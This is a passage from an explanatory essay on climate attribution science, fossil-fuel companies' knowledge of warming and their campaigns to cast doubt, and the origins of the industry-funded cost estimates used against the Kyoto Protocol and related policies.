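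McKitrick (2023), in *Climate attribution method overstates “fingerprints” of external forcing*, also objected to total least squares, a technique climate scientists often use to correct for random errors in the patterns that models generate. These errors make the coefficients from ordinary regression too low, but correcting for them this way requires assuming how large they are relative to the errors in the observations. In McKitrick's simulations, where the right answer was known in advance, the correction usually made the coefficients too high, and it could produce a positive coefficient even when the true one was zero. Two climate journals rejected the paper after referees insisted that the number of model runs averaged together determines the size of the errors. McKitrick replied that this is true only if the errors in a single run are as large as those in the observations, and a statistics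 journal, *Environmetrics*, published the paper.

McKitrick concluded that twenty years of detection claims are "likely meaningless" unless researchers checked that the technique suited their data. That seems too strong. By McKitrick's own account, ordinary regression gives an unbiased estimate when the true coefficient is zero and an estimate that is too low when the coefficient is positive, so this bias can't explain a human influence that ordinary regression detects. If McKitrick is right, some studies have overstated the size of the human effect, and the world can emit somewhat more carbon than they imply before it reaches a given temperature.

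### The Energy Department's 2025 report

McKitrick was also one of the five scientists who wrote the report that the EPA relied on when it first proposed to rescind its endangerment finding. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the five, and his department published their report in July 2025. In its summary, the Department of Energy (2025) did not dispute that human emissions affect the climate. It said that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good. It also made the futility argument, saying that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

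The group did challenge some of the evidence on attribution, citing Santer's research. Santer called the claim "demonstrably incorrect", according to AlphaGalileo's *DOE climate report ‘demonstrably incorrect’, say leading scientists in new analysis*. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) answered it with the fingerprint described above. Satellites show a warming troposphere and a cooling stratosphere, in agreement with current climate models. The argument continued in RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a reply to the physicist Steven Koonin, one of the group's five members.

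Dessler and Kopp's *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), to which dozens of scientists contributed, found that the working group had failed to represent how much the evidence had strengthened since 2009. In *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?*, Dessler accused the group of confusing attribution with emergence. A trend "emerges" when it stands clearly outside the range of natural variability. Human influence can make storms or droughts worse for decades before a trend emerges, so the lack of a clear trend doesn't rule out human influence. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied in *Bunk from the Brink* that Dessler himself had misunderstood the science.

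In September 2025 the National Academies (2025), which advise the US government on science, concluded in their own review that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. The department had dissolved the group of five earlier that month, after a lawsuit, but did not withdraw the group's report.

Dessler and Kopp compared the report's approach to the tobacco industry's efforts to create artificial doubt. Errors alone can't prove that motive. Judith Curry, a climatologist and another of the five, defended the work in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), on the blog Climate Etc., and complained that scientists had responded with "whining and posturing" and very little serious criticism. Nothing in her defence suggests insincerity. But an official who picks five sceptics from a field where sceptics are a small minority can lead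 the public to overestimate how much doubt there is, even if all five are sincere.

### Whose emissions?

Source attribution starts from the Carbon Majors database, which records how much coal, oil, gas and cement the largest producers have sold. Researchers add the emissions from a company's own operations to the much larger emissions from customers burning its products. They then run a climate model with and without those emissions and treat the difference as the company's contribution.

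Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, extended the calculation to economic losses by tracing each company's emissions to global warming, the warming to extreme heat in particular places, and the heat to lost output. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020, with the worst harm in tropical regions that had done least to cause it. The range is wide because uncertainty builds up with each step. The framework covers only extreme heat, so hurricane victims could not easily use it, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*.

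*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) examined 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and the emissions of 180 producers. It found that a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough on their own to make possible at least 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate.

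A slight warming can make a heatwave many times more likely, yet still rare, if its temperature was almost impossible in the old climate. Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 ‘more intense’ heatwaves* reports that emissions linked to the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average, but made 51 of them at least 10,000 times more likely. A 10,000-fold increase gives a fraction of attributable risk of 0.9999. Several companies can each have a fraction close to 1 for the same heatwave, so these fractions are not shares of the blame that add up to 100%. They are also very uncertain for the most extreme heatwaves because such events are so rare, as Scientific American noted.

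Scientists can't use physics to decide how to divide the responsibility. When Aramco pumps oil, a refinery in Texas processes it and a driver in Ohio burns it, the same carbon dioxide could count against the producer, the refiner, the driver, Saudi Arabia or the United States. Quilcaille declined to assign legal responsibility, telling *Nature* that a scientist could say only that each producer had made heatwaves hotter and more likely. Plaintiffs argue that the producers should pay, partly because they misled the public about what they knew. No climate lawsuit anywhere had won damages by May 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

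A defendant can accept all of this science and still resist limits. Aramco's 0.04°C is about 2% of the 1.7°C that climate change added to the average heatwave, so the company could argue that its restraint would make almost no difference. The EPA made a similar argument about emissions from new US vehicles. But the 180 producers together account for about 0.7°C of the 1.3°C of global warming up to 2023, according to Eco-Business' *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 ‘more intense’ heatwaves*. Excusing each producer because its share is small would leave no one responsible for more than half of the warming.

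## What did fossil-fuel companies know, and how did they produce doubt?

By the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists were telling its managers about as much as anyone then knew about global warming, including how much was uncertain. Its rival Mobil had access to the same science, but Mobil, and later the merged ExxonMobil, bought advertisements that emphasized the uncertainty and left out most of what scientists did know. Oil companies also joined coal, electricity and car companies in the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), which did the same for whole industries.

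### What Exxon's scientists projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 global temperature projections, in seven memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

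Ten of the 16 projected trends matched the observed ones within the margin of error. Twelve matched when the researchers allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. On average, the company's scientists had projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government scientists had projected 0.19°C.

Supran and his co-authors also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. If the no-warming forecast is typically wrong by 0.5 degrees and the projection by 0.15, the projection scores 70%. The company's projections averaged 67%, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%.

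Exxon's projections were accurate, but the company could not know in 1982 that they would come true. Its staff wrote that year that there was no unambiguous evidence that the planet was warming, and that nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995. In 1990, independent scientists with similar models still thought the warming so far might be natural. In ten internal reports and one paper, company scientists estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced a discernible human influence in 1995.

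ExxonMobil's early projections undermine what its leaders said later. In 2004 the company said that uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change, although its scientists had correctly predicted that this role would be detectable by about then. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

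### Memos, papers and advertisements

When journalists published Exxon's internal documents in 2015, the company accused them of picking out damaging statements and invited the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes responded to this invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They coded 187 documents by whether the text accepted that climate change was real and human-caused. The sample included 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements in the style of editorials.

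| Kind of document | Number | Taking a position | Accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt and two were mixed. Nine advertorials expressing doubt ran in 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations. In one of them, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". This has the same form as the argument in the decision rule, that the benefit of restraint is doubtful and so the decision should be based on its cost.

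The 80% for internal documents depends on a judgement about which doubts were reasonable. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts that humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had not yet settled those points. Without this allowance, 61% of the internal documents that took a position were mixed, and only 17% simply accepted human-caused warming. Exxon's managers were therefore reading about a probable danger with real uncertainties, and the company repeated the uncertainties in its advertorials.

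Comparing the internal documents with the advertorials partly means comparing different decades, because all but two of the documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The peer-reviewed papers are a better match, because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials and contradicted them. But one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of the 72 papers, so they show the views of Exxon's main climate researcher rather than those of a whole department. Kheshgi also contributed to Chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 report, which the GCC attacked. Exxon had staff on the GCC's science committee at about the same time.

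Few people outside the field would have read Kheshgi's papers. Half of the peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer, whereas the advertorials reached millions of readers. Starting in 1972, Mobil bought a regular Thursday space in the *New York Times*, at a discounted price of roughly $31,000 per advertorial in 2016 dollars.

Exxon's staff wrote in a 1980 communications plan that the research mattered because public decisions about carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". In a 1988 memo, they proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. These two documents are the best evidence that Exxon chose to emphasize doubt in public with regulation in mind.

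### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil has said that it researched climate change openly for decades. Supran and Oreskes agree that it didn't suppress the research. They accused it of telling the public something different from what its scientists published. In a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), they complained that the company was answering a charge they had not made.

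In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a more detailed criticism in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarizes it, but the outlet is hardly neutral because it published many of the Exxon documents itself. Swarup objected that the study covered only a small fraction of Mobil's advertorials, chosen by Greenpeace, and that it treated Exxon and Mobil as one company even before they merged in 1999. He also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, that criticized the study's method.

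The objection about the merger is stronger. The internal memos came largely from Exxon, while the advertorials before 1999 came from Mobil, then a competitor, so a conflict between them does not show that either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered this objection by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which shows that Mobil knew the mainstream view long before it advertised against it. The report's writers noted considerable uncertainty, but also that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7°C to 3.3°C and that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the public became alarmed.

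Supran and Oreskes responded to the objection about their sample by saying that no more than 4% of the advertorials took any position on human-caused warming. Their follow-up, *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* (2020), examined 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had both communicated doubt, and that ExxonMobil continued to do so after the merger. Swarup did not disclose that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review for use in lawsuits.

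The critics have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the governments suing the company. These interests don't change what is in the documents, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings anyone can check, such as the text of an advertorial, than to judgements about how to classify a memo with mixed content.

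*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* reported that, after the 2023 study, a spokesman said the company's understanding of climate science had developed along with that of other scientists. His statement fairly describes the memos and papers, about which Supran and Oreskes had said much the same in 2017, but it does not explain the advertorials.

ExxonMobil later came to rely on talk of climate "risk" and of consumers' "demand" for energy, according to *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), which analysed 180 of the company's documents. The emphasis on demand shifts the argument from whether humans cause warming to which humans are responsible.

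### The Global Climate Coalition

The GCC began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers, with 16 member organisations. Its founders included the oil companies Shell, Texaco and Amoco, the coal company Peabody, the electricity companies Southern Company and American Electric Power, and the trade associations for oil, coal and electricity. By June 1991 it had 79 members.

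Oil was never the largest group in the coalition. According to Brulle, electricity companies and the coal, steel and railway sector each made up about 22% of the membership on average. Oil and gas accounted for 15%, and chemicals and transport for 12% each. The major oil companies were also represented by their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API). Nobody outside the coalition knows how its members divided control.

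Members funded the GCC entirely through dues, which in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. The coalition's income rose from just over $400,000 that year to $1.7 million in 1997, when it spent more than $2 million. Its recorded spending totals $8.3 million. No separate accounts exist for the years before 1994, and the total excludes members' spending on their own campaigns. Even so, the sum is small for industries of this size, so any large effect must have come from how the GCC used the money.

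The coalition's scientists knew that some of its arguments were weak. In 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, drafted a primer on climate change for its members. He reviewed the main contrarian theories, such as the claim that changes in the sun explained the warming, and found that they did not offer "convincing arguments against the conventional model". The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), which draws on documents from lawsuits, reports that the committee removed this section before approving the primer. In the same month that Bernstein wrote his draft, the coalition cited some of the same contrarian scientists in its bulletin and told readers that there was no credible evidence of human-caused climate change. It kept using such arguments until at least 1999.

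The Climate Investigations Center campaigns against the industry, but Supran and Oreskes quote the same passage from the primer. It is less clear how much the passage proves, because the approved version concluded that claims of a significant human impact so far "seem unsubstantiated", and in 1995 a cautious scientist could still have thought so. One can reject the solar theory and also think that nobody has yet detected a human influence. Removing the passage is harder to defend, because it kept the coalition's own assessment of the contrarian theories from the people to whom the coalition was recommending them.

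Some members left the GCC as the evidence grew. BP left first, in 1996, and said that the time to consider policy was when the link between greenhouse gases and climate change could no longer be discounted, not when it was conclusively proven. BP was rejecting the level of proof the GCC required more than its reading of the science. Ford left in 1999 and later acknowledged that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s before it "started listening".

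### How the campaigns worked

The GCC's publications relied on a small group of scientists with real credentials, including Patrick Michaels, Richard Lindzen and Sallie Baliunas, so it rarely needed to invent anything. In 1992, the day before the IPCC was to present an assessment, the coalition held a press conference where Michaels and another critic, Fred Singer, said there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. A reporter who heard the two sides on successive days could easily have thought scientists were evenly divided.

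The GCC also sponsored reports. Shortly before the 1995 climate conference in Berlin, it published one by the forecasting company AccuWeather that found no increase in severe weather. The US government's National Climatic Data Center had reported an increase. In 1997 the GCC gave money to the American Council on Science and Health for a report on climate and health. The council then published a report that argued against restricting fossil fuels and did not mention the GCC's funding.

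Some attacks targeted individuals, such as the one on Ben Santer over Chapter 8. An IPCC official later called that effort "totally ineffective". Other researchers may still have learned from it how a prominent role in the IPCC could hurt them, though no one has measured that effect.

Demanding more research is the hardest of these techniques to criticize, because scientists do it all the time. It becomes a way to postpone a decision indefinitely when no finding would ever satisfy the demand. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil proposed research partnerships that would work towards a consensus, although the IPCC had published one two years earlier.

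The API's Global Climate Science Communications Plan of April 1998 combined several of these methods. People from the institute, Exxon, Chevron, Southern Company and several conservative groups drafted it. They wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, and to set up a centre to supply journalists and politicians with material, at a cost of $5 million over two years.

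The *New York Times* revealed the plan that month, and industry representatives said it was only a proposal. It is therefore better evidence of what its drafters wanted than of what companies later did. The drafters were unusually clear about their aim, defining success by what the public would believe rather than by what research might discover.

### Who paid the doubters?

Brulle found it unclear whether the GCC itself paid contrarian scientists to write reports or put their names to newspaper articles. He thinks the coalition clearly did pay some people to promote its positions as apparently independent "third parties". The Climate Investigations Center has found an application by Singer for funding, which makes a financial link more plausible but doesn't show that he was paid.

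In a 2014 study, *Institutionalizing delay*, Brulle looked beyond the coalition at 91 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed climate policy. Their combined income from 2003 to 2010 was just over $900 million a year. Some news reports wrongly treated that figure as the budget for climate denial. It is not, because many of the groups also work on taxes, health care and other issues, and tax records do not show how much they spend on each.

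The study also does not show that the money came from industry. Brulle could trace an average of $64 million a year, or about 7% of the total, to charitable foundations. Most of that came from conservative foundations, whose donors may oppose regulation on principle. A growing share passed through funds that hide the original donor, so the fossil-fuel industry could have given much more than the records show, or little.

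Justin Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) examined whether organisations' funding was associated with what they wrote about climate change. Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 organisations produced between 1993 and 2013, and noted which organisations received money from ExxonMobil or from the foundations of the Koch family, whose company refines oil. The recipients were more likely to write polarizing texts, and over time their themes diverged from those of the other organisations.

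Farrell concluded that corporate money influenced what the organisations wrote. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if donors chose groups whose views they already liked. In that case, the money would have amplified the doubt without creating it. That would still count as manufactured doubt, but the distinction affects estimates of how much doubt would have remained without the companies, since the groups might have written much the same things for a smaller audience.

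### How honest results can mislead

A company can create a false impression without paying any scientists. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, based on the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In the model, scientists test an uncertain option against a familiar one and share their results with one another. Policymakers do no research, but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees all the results and passes on only those that favour the worse option.

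Suppose an old treatment works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but people know only that the new one's rate is either 55% or 45%. Twenty scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients, and 110 of the 200 recover. Each recovery multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Someone who initially thought there was a 25% chance that the new treatment was better would be 95% sure after seeing all twenty studies.

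But results vary a lot between studies of ten patients. Each study has a 26% chance of showing four recoveries or fewer, so about five of the twenty will seem to favour the old treatment. Those five might together show 18 recoveries among 50 patients.

An official who also starts at 25% hears directly from four other scientists, who report 22 recoveries among 40 patients. The official's belief rises to 43%. The maker of the old treatment then sends over the five unfavourable studies, and the belief falls to 4%, even though every study was honest and the official did the arithmetic correctly.

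Weatherall and his co-authors ran simulations with many rounds of research. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the difference between the options was larger, or if each study was bigger. They often did worse when there were more scientists but each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from. A long scientific debate could also help the propagandist by giving them more time to find and publicize such results.

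A propagandist who pays for research can get the same effect by withholding some of it. With enough money to study 1,000 patients, the propagandist's best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the better treatment fails. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that the treatment is better.

The model fits tobacco better than it fits global warming. Medical researchers can run many small, separate trials, but climate scientists have only one Earth to study and share a few long temperature records. Selective use of data is still possible because temperatures differ between regions and periods. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. The data were real, but Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced them,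 called their use "very misleading" because the temperature of one stretch of ocean is weak evidence about the whole planet.

In the model, officials also don't consider how the propagandist chose the studies. If they knew that the maker of the old treatment forwards all the results unfavourable to the new one, and only those, five such results out of twenty would not alarm them, since chance would produce about that many even if the new treatment were better. Officials can only make that correction if they know who chose the studies, and the GCC often made this difficult. It paid spokespeople who appeared independent and funded a health group that did not disclose the money. At the 1996 climate conference in Geneva, according to the Climate Investigations Center, 17 of the 45 delegates with ties to the coalition wore the badges of other organisations.

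## Where did the estimates of economic and competitive harm come from?

The advertisements that questioned climate science often also told readers what emission limits would cost them. Many of the figures came from economists hired by the oil industry. Some of the costs were real and also appeared in government models. But the industry's economists put no value on the damage that limits would prevent, and the companies that advertised their results seldom mentioned who had paid for the work.

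### Charles River Associates

In *Weaponizing economics*, Franta (2021) traced the work of a small group of economists, most of which they did for the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Franta has advised on climate lawsuits, but much of his evidence, such as testimony and speeches in Congress, is public.

In 1991 the API, the oil industry's trade association, commissioned the firm's David Montgomery to estimate the cost of cutting US carbon dioxide emissions by 20%. Montgomery concluded that the cut would require a tax of $200 a ton and lower national output by 1.7% by 2020. He also claimed, on little evidence, that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit until 2100.

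The following year William O'Keefe, an API executive, wrote to the *New York Times* that there was no solid evidence for catastrophic warming. He quoted the $200 tax and described Charles River Associates as "an economics research organization", without mentioning that the API had paid for its study. He also made the result sound worse by saying that merely holding emissions steady could require the tax and that output could fall by 2% in the late 1990s. The firm had acknowledged the API's funding in its report, so the publicity was mainly to blame for misleading people.

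The API hired Montgomery again in 1993 to estimate the cost of President Clinton's proposed energy tax. At the press conference, someone asked him whether the study was independent and scientific or "commissioned to meet your client's expectations". "It was certainly the first," he replied. From 1996 to 1998, the API paid Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and other colleagues to estimate the cost of a climate treaty, and US car manufacturers paid for another study.

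For more than a decade afterwards, members of Congress quoted the firm's figures against bills to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and against regulation by the EPA. One member called the firm "independent" in 2009. Franta doesn't identify the client for every later study. He credits the firm with a key role in defeating these policies, but the speeches show only that opponents found the figures useful. Senator James Inhofe, who quoted them repeatedly, would probably have voted the same way without them.

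The industry's speakers were much more certain about the costs than about the science. In 1997 Montgomery told a House committee that there was "no uncertainty that there will be costs", and called his estimate a lower bound. That year Mobil ran an advertorial in which it cited the firm and said climatologists were still unsure "how – or even if" man-made greenhouse gases were linked to warming.

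Under the decision rule, the two claims together can lead a state to refuse restraint when neither would alone. In the earlier example, a state accepted restraint because the expected benefit was 80 and the total cost 50. It still accepts if doubt lowers the expected benefit to 60, or if a study leads it to believe that the direct cost is 40 rather than 20, which raises the total cost to 70. If both happen, the benefit is 60 and the cost 70, so it refuses.

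### How the models arrived at a cost

Montgomery and his colleagues used a general equilibrium model, which represents a whole economy and assumes that firms and households already make the best use of labour, capital and energy. In such a model, a limit on emissions always makes them worse off, because it forces them to do something they had chosen not to do. The model leaves out cases such as a factory that could save money by replacing its wasteful motors but hasn't done so. Bernstein told Franta in 2017 that he thought the API knew such a model would show a cost. But the assumption is standard in economics, and the White House used the same type of model to argue that the Kyoto Protocol would be cheap. The assumption explains why the firm always found a cost, but not why the cost was high.

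The firm also left out the value of preventing warming and air pollution. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion now and prevents $60 billion of damage in 50 years. A study that counts only costs will report a loss of $10 billion. Economists value future money less than money today, so they discount the benefit before comparing it with the cost. At 3% a year, $60 billion in 50 years is worth $13.7 billion now, so the policy has a net gain of $3.7 billion.

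That gain depends on the discount rate and on how likely the damage is thought to be. At 5% a year, the avoided damage is worth $5.2 billion today, and the policy loses $4.8 billion. At 3%, an official who thinks the damage has an even chance of happening would value preventing it at $6.8 billion, and the policy loses $3.2 billion. An economist who leaves out the damage gets the same result as an official who is certain there will be none.

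"What bothers me is that our analysis just talked about the costs," Bernstein said. He still considered the estimates sound, but thought they were suited to comparing ways of reaching the same target. He objected when people used them to argue for doing nothing.

The Clinton White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) did not calculate the value of avoided damage either, but it told readers about the omission. It also cited economist William Cline's estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the US economy about $89 billion a year. Kyoto alone would have prevented only part of that cost.

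The 1997 study's treatment of clean energy is harder to defend. The economists assumed that countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy. Once the carbon price was high enough, a carbon-free source would meet any further demand, but it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in their optimistic case. Few people in 1997 could have predicted how cheap solar power would become, but a careful forecaster would at least have included a case in which the price kept falling. The assumption that clean energy would stay expensive matters more for the later years, because new technology needs time to spread.

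The last important assumption was about emissions trading. The Kyoto Protocol allowed a country to meet part of its target by paying for cuts abroad. If avoiding a ton of emissions costs $200 in Ohio and $20 in Russia, an American company can pay for the Russian cut and save most of the money. *Reducing U.S. greenhouse gas emissions*, by the US government's energy forecaster, the Energy Information Administration, shows how much this matters within a single model. The agency projected a carbon price of $348 a ton in 2010 if the United States made all its cuts at home, and $67 if it could buy enough reductions elsewhere to let its own emissions rise to 24% above the 1990 level.

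Nobody knew in 1998 how much emissions trading there would be, because governments had not written the rules. The forecasting firm WEFA, which also worked for the oil industry, assumed there would be none even by 2020. The White House assumed for its headline figure that important developing countries would take part, although they had refused to accept targets.

### What the Kyoto figures measured

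Four figures from the public debate show how hard it was for a voter to compare the estimates.

| Figure | Who promoted it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to $580 per ton | Mobil | The price of emitting a ton of carbon, from the low estimate for 2010 to the high estimate for 2030 |
| $2,700 per family | Global Climate Coalition | Apparently, lost national output in a year divided by the number of households, with no trading |
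| $120 billion | A study that the coalition sponsored | Probably lost output in 2010, with some trading |
| $7 billion to $12 billion | White House | The yearly cost of the resources used to cut emissions, with wide trading |

Mobil's range is for a ton of carbon, which is equivalent to 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. Most people now state carbon prices per ton of carbon dioxide, which would make the range about $55 to $158. The range is also the price of the last and most expensive ton a country cuts, so multiplying it by all the tons cut gives far too high a total cost.

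WEFA's study illustrates the difference. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Summary Comparison of Analyses*, WEFA expected the United States to cut 453 million tons of carbon in 2010 at a price of $265 a ton. If the cost of cutting each additional ton rises steadily from zero to $265, the average is half that, and the total is $60 billion. The agency's *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol* gives the same figure for WEFA's "potential" loss, the part that no government policy could avoid. But WEFA's full estimate of lost output was $332 billion. The other $272 billion came from the disruption of adjusting, such as unemployment while workers moved between industries.

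The $2,700 figure comes from the same study. Brulle reports that the Global Climate Coalition commissioned it and that it put the "direct impact" on a family of four at that amount. *Don't Know? Won't Tell?*, an article critical of Kyoto, gives $2,700 as the yearly cost to the average household, alongside a $300 billion fall in national output. Dividing $300 billion by $2,700 gives about 111 million, roughly the number of American households, so the $2,700 seems to be each household's share of lost output rather than an increase in its bills. The Global Climate Coalition (2000) calculated household costs this way in a later summary. Each household's share of the unavoidable loss would be only about $500.

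The $120 billion estimate is ten times the White House's $12 billion, but most of the gap comes from differences in definition if the larger figure came from the forecasting firm DRI. Brulle found the $120 billion in an article of August 1998, a month after DRI had estimated $118 billion of lost output. DRI's figure includes adjustment costs, which the White House's excludes. The Energy Information Administration puts DRI's unavoidable loss at $32 billion, including payments for foreign permits. On the same basis, the White House's estimate was $26 billion with trading only among industrialized countries, and it fell to $12 billion only when developing countries joined the trading.

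Adjustment costs are real to someone who loses a job, so the larger figures were not false. But good tax and interest-rate policy could in theory reduce those costs, and the advertisements left this out.

None of the four figures measures what the United States would lose relative to its rivals. In the decision rule, they are estimates of *c*, not *L*. The coalition made the competitive argument separately. Its 2000 summary warned that American companies would face more competition from imports, because developing countries had no limits and their energy might become cheaper. Yet in 1996 Montgomery and his colleagues had estimated that a treaty could cost developed countries 3.5% of their output and developing countries about half as much, because rich customers would buy fewer exports from developing countries. If so, developed countries' loss relative to developing countries was only about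 half their total loss.

### What other models found

Economists outside the oil industry also found substantial costs. The Energy Information Administration asked six groups, including its own analysts, what would happen if the United States cut its emissions to 7% below the 1990 level without any trading.

| Model | Who funded or ran it | Carbon price in 2010 | Carbon price in 2020 | Lost output in 2010 |
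|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles River Associates | Partly the oil industry | $295 | $316 | 2.1% |
| WEFA | Partly the oil industry | $265 | $360 | 3.2% |
| Electric Power Research Institute | Electricity companies | $280 | $251 | 1.0% |
| MIT | US government and energy companies | $266 | $147 | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Federal laboratory | $221 | $286 | Not given |
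| Energy Information Administration | US government | $348 | $305 | 4.2% |

Charles River Associates' estimates for 2010 were well within the range of estimates. The government's forecasters expected a higher carbon price and twice the loss of output that the firm did. They thought the firm's approach probably understated the costs because it grouped many industries together. They also criticized the Pacific Northwest laboratory, whose model the White House used, for overstating how quickly consumers could adapt.

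Franta points out that fossil-fuel companies also funded MIT's climate economics programme, so its agreement with Charles River Associates' estimates is not fully independent. That objection doesn't apply to the Energy Information Administration, which was part of an administration that supported the treaty.

The industry's estimates were more pessimistic than the government's for 2020, though not for 2010. The federal Energy Information Administration expected a painful transition followed by recovery, with the loss of output shrinking from 4.2% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2020 as efficient and low-carbon technology spread. Charles River Associates expected a permanent burden, with the loss growing from 2.1% to 2.4%. Part of the difference comes from its forecast of faster economic growth, and part of the rest from its pessimism about technology.

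Some critics of Kyoto did consider the benefits and still opposed it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that even the cheapest version cost too much, because climate models predicted that the treaty would prevent very little warming. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, a working paper, concluded that catastrophes would have to be "exceedingly likely" for the treaty to make sense. These arguments are better than a cost estimate alone, but they depend on how likely and how harmful severe warming is, which the campaigns of doubt disputed.

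The oil industry paid for studies that covered only the cost, chose which results to publicize, and often did not mention its own role when publicizing them. The evidence suggests that it did not need to pay for an exaggerated figure for 2010.

### Australia's model

In Australia, government economists produced the estimates, and industry helped pay for them. The Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE) began building a model called MEGABARE in 1993 to estimate the cost of cutting emissions, and later developed a successor, GIGABARE. The government had told ABARE to raise a growing share of its budget from outside sources, eventually 40%, so ABARE offered sponsors seats on a steering committee. A seat on the GIGABARE committee cost A$50,000 a year.

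The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Report of the investigation into ABARE's External Funding* (1998) lists Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, the mining company BHP and the Australian Coal Association among the sponsors. Industry paid about 25% of the cost of MEGABARE and 45% of GIGABARE's budget for 1996–97. The Australia Institute, a think tank that opposed the modelling, wrote that fossil-fuel industries had provided most of the money, but both of these shares are below half.

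The Ombudsman investigated because ABARE had refused the Australian Conservation Foundation's request to join the committee without paying. She found that the fee shut out groups with little money, and that a committee on such an important public question should have included a balance of interests. She also found it misleading that ABARE had published its main MEGABARE report without acknowledging the industry funding. ABARE had also named an economist as an external referee of that report, although he said he had only assessed it editorially.

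She did not question the integrity of the modelling, and did not examine the model itself. ABARE argued that its assumptions favoured no industry and that its sponsors' interests were too varied for them to impose a single view. Alan Powell, the committee's independent technical adviser, resigned in 1997, partly because ABARE had made too little progress on documentation that would let outsiders check the model. He still thought it unlikely that sponsors had improperly influenced the published results.

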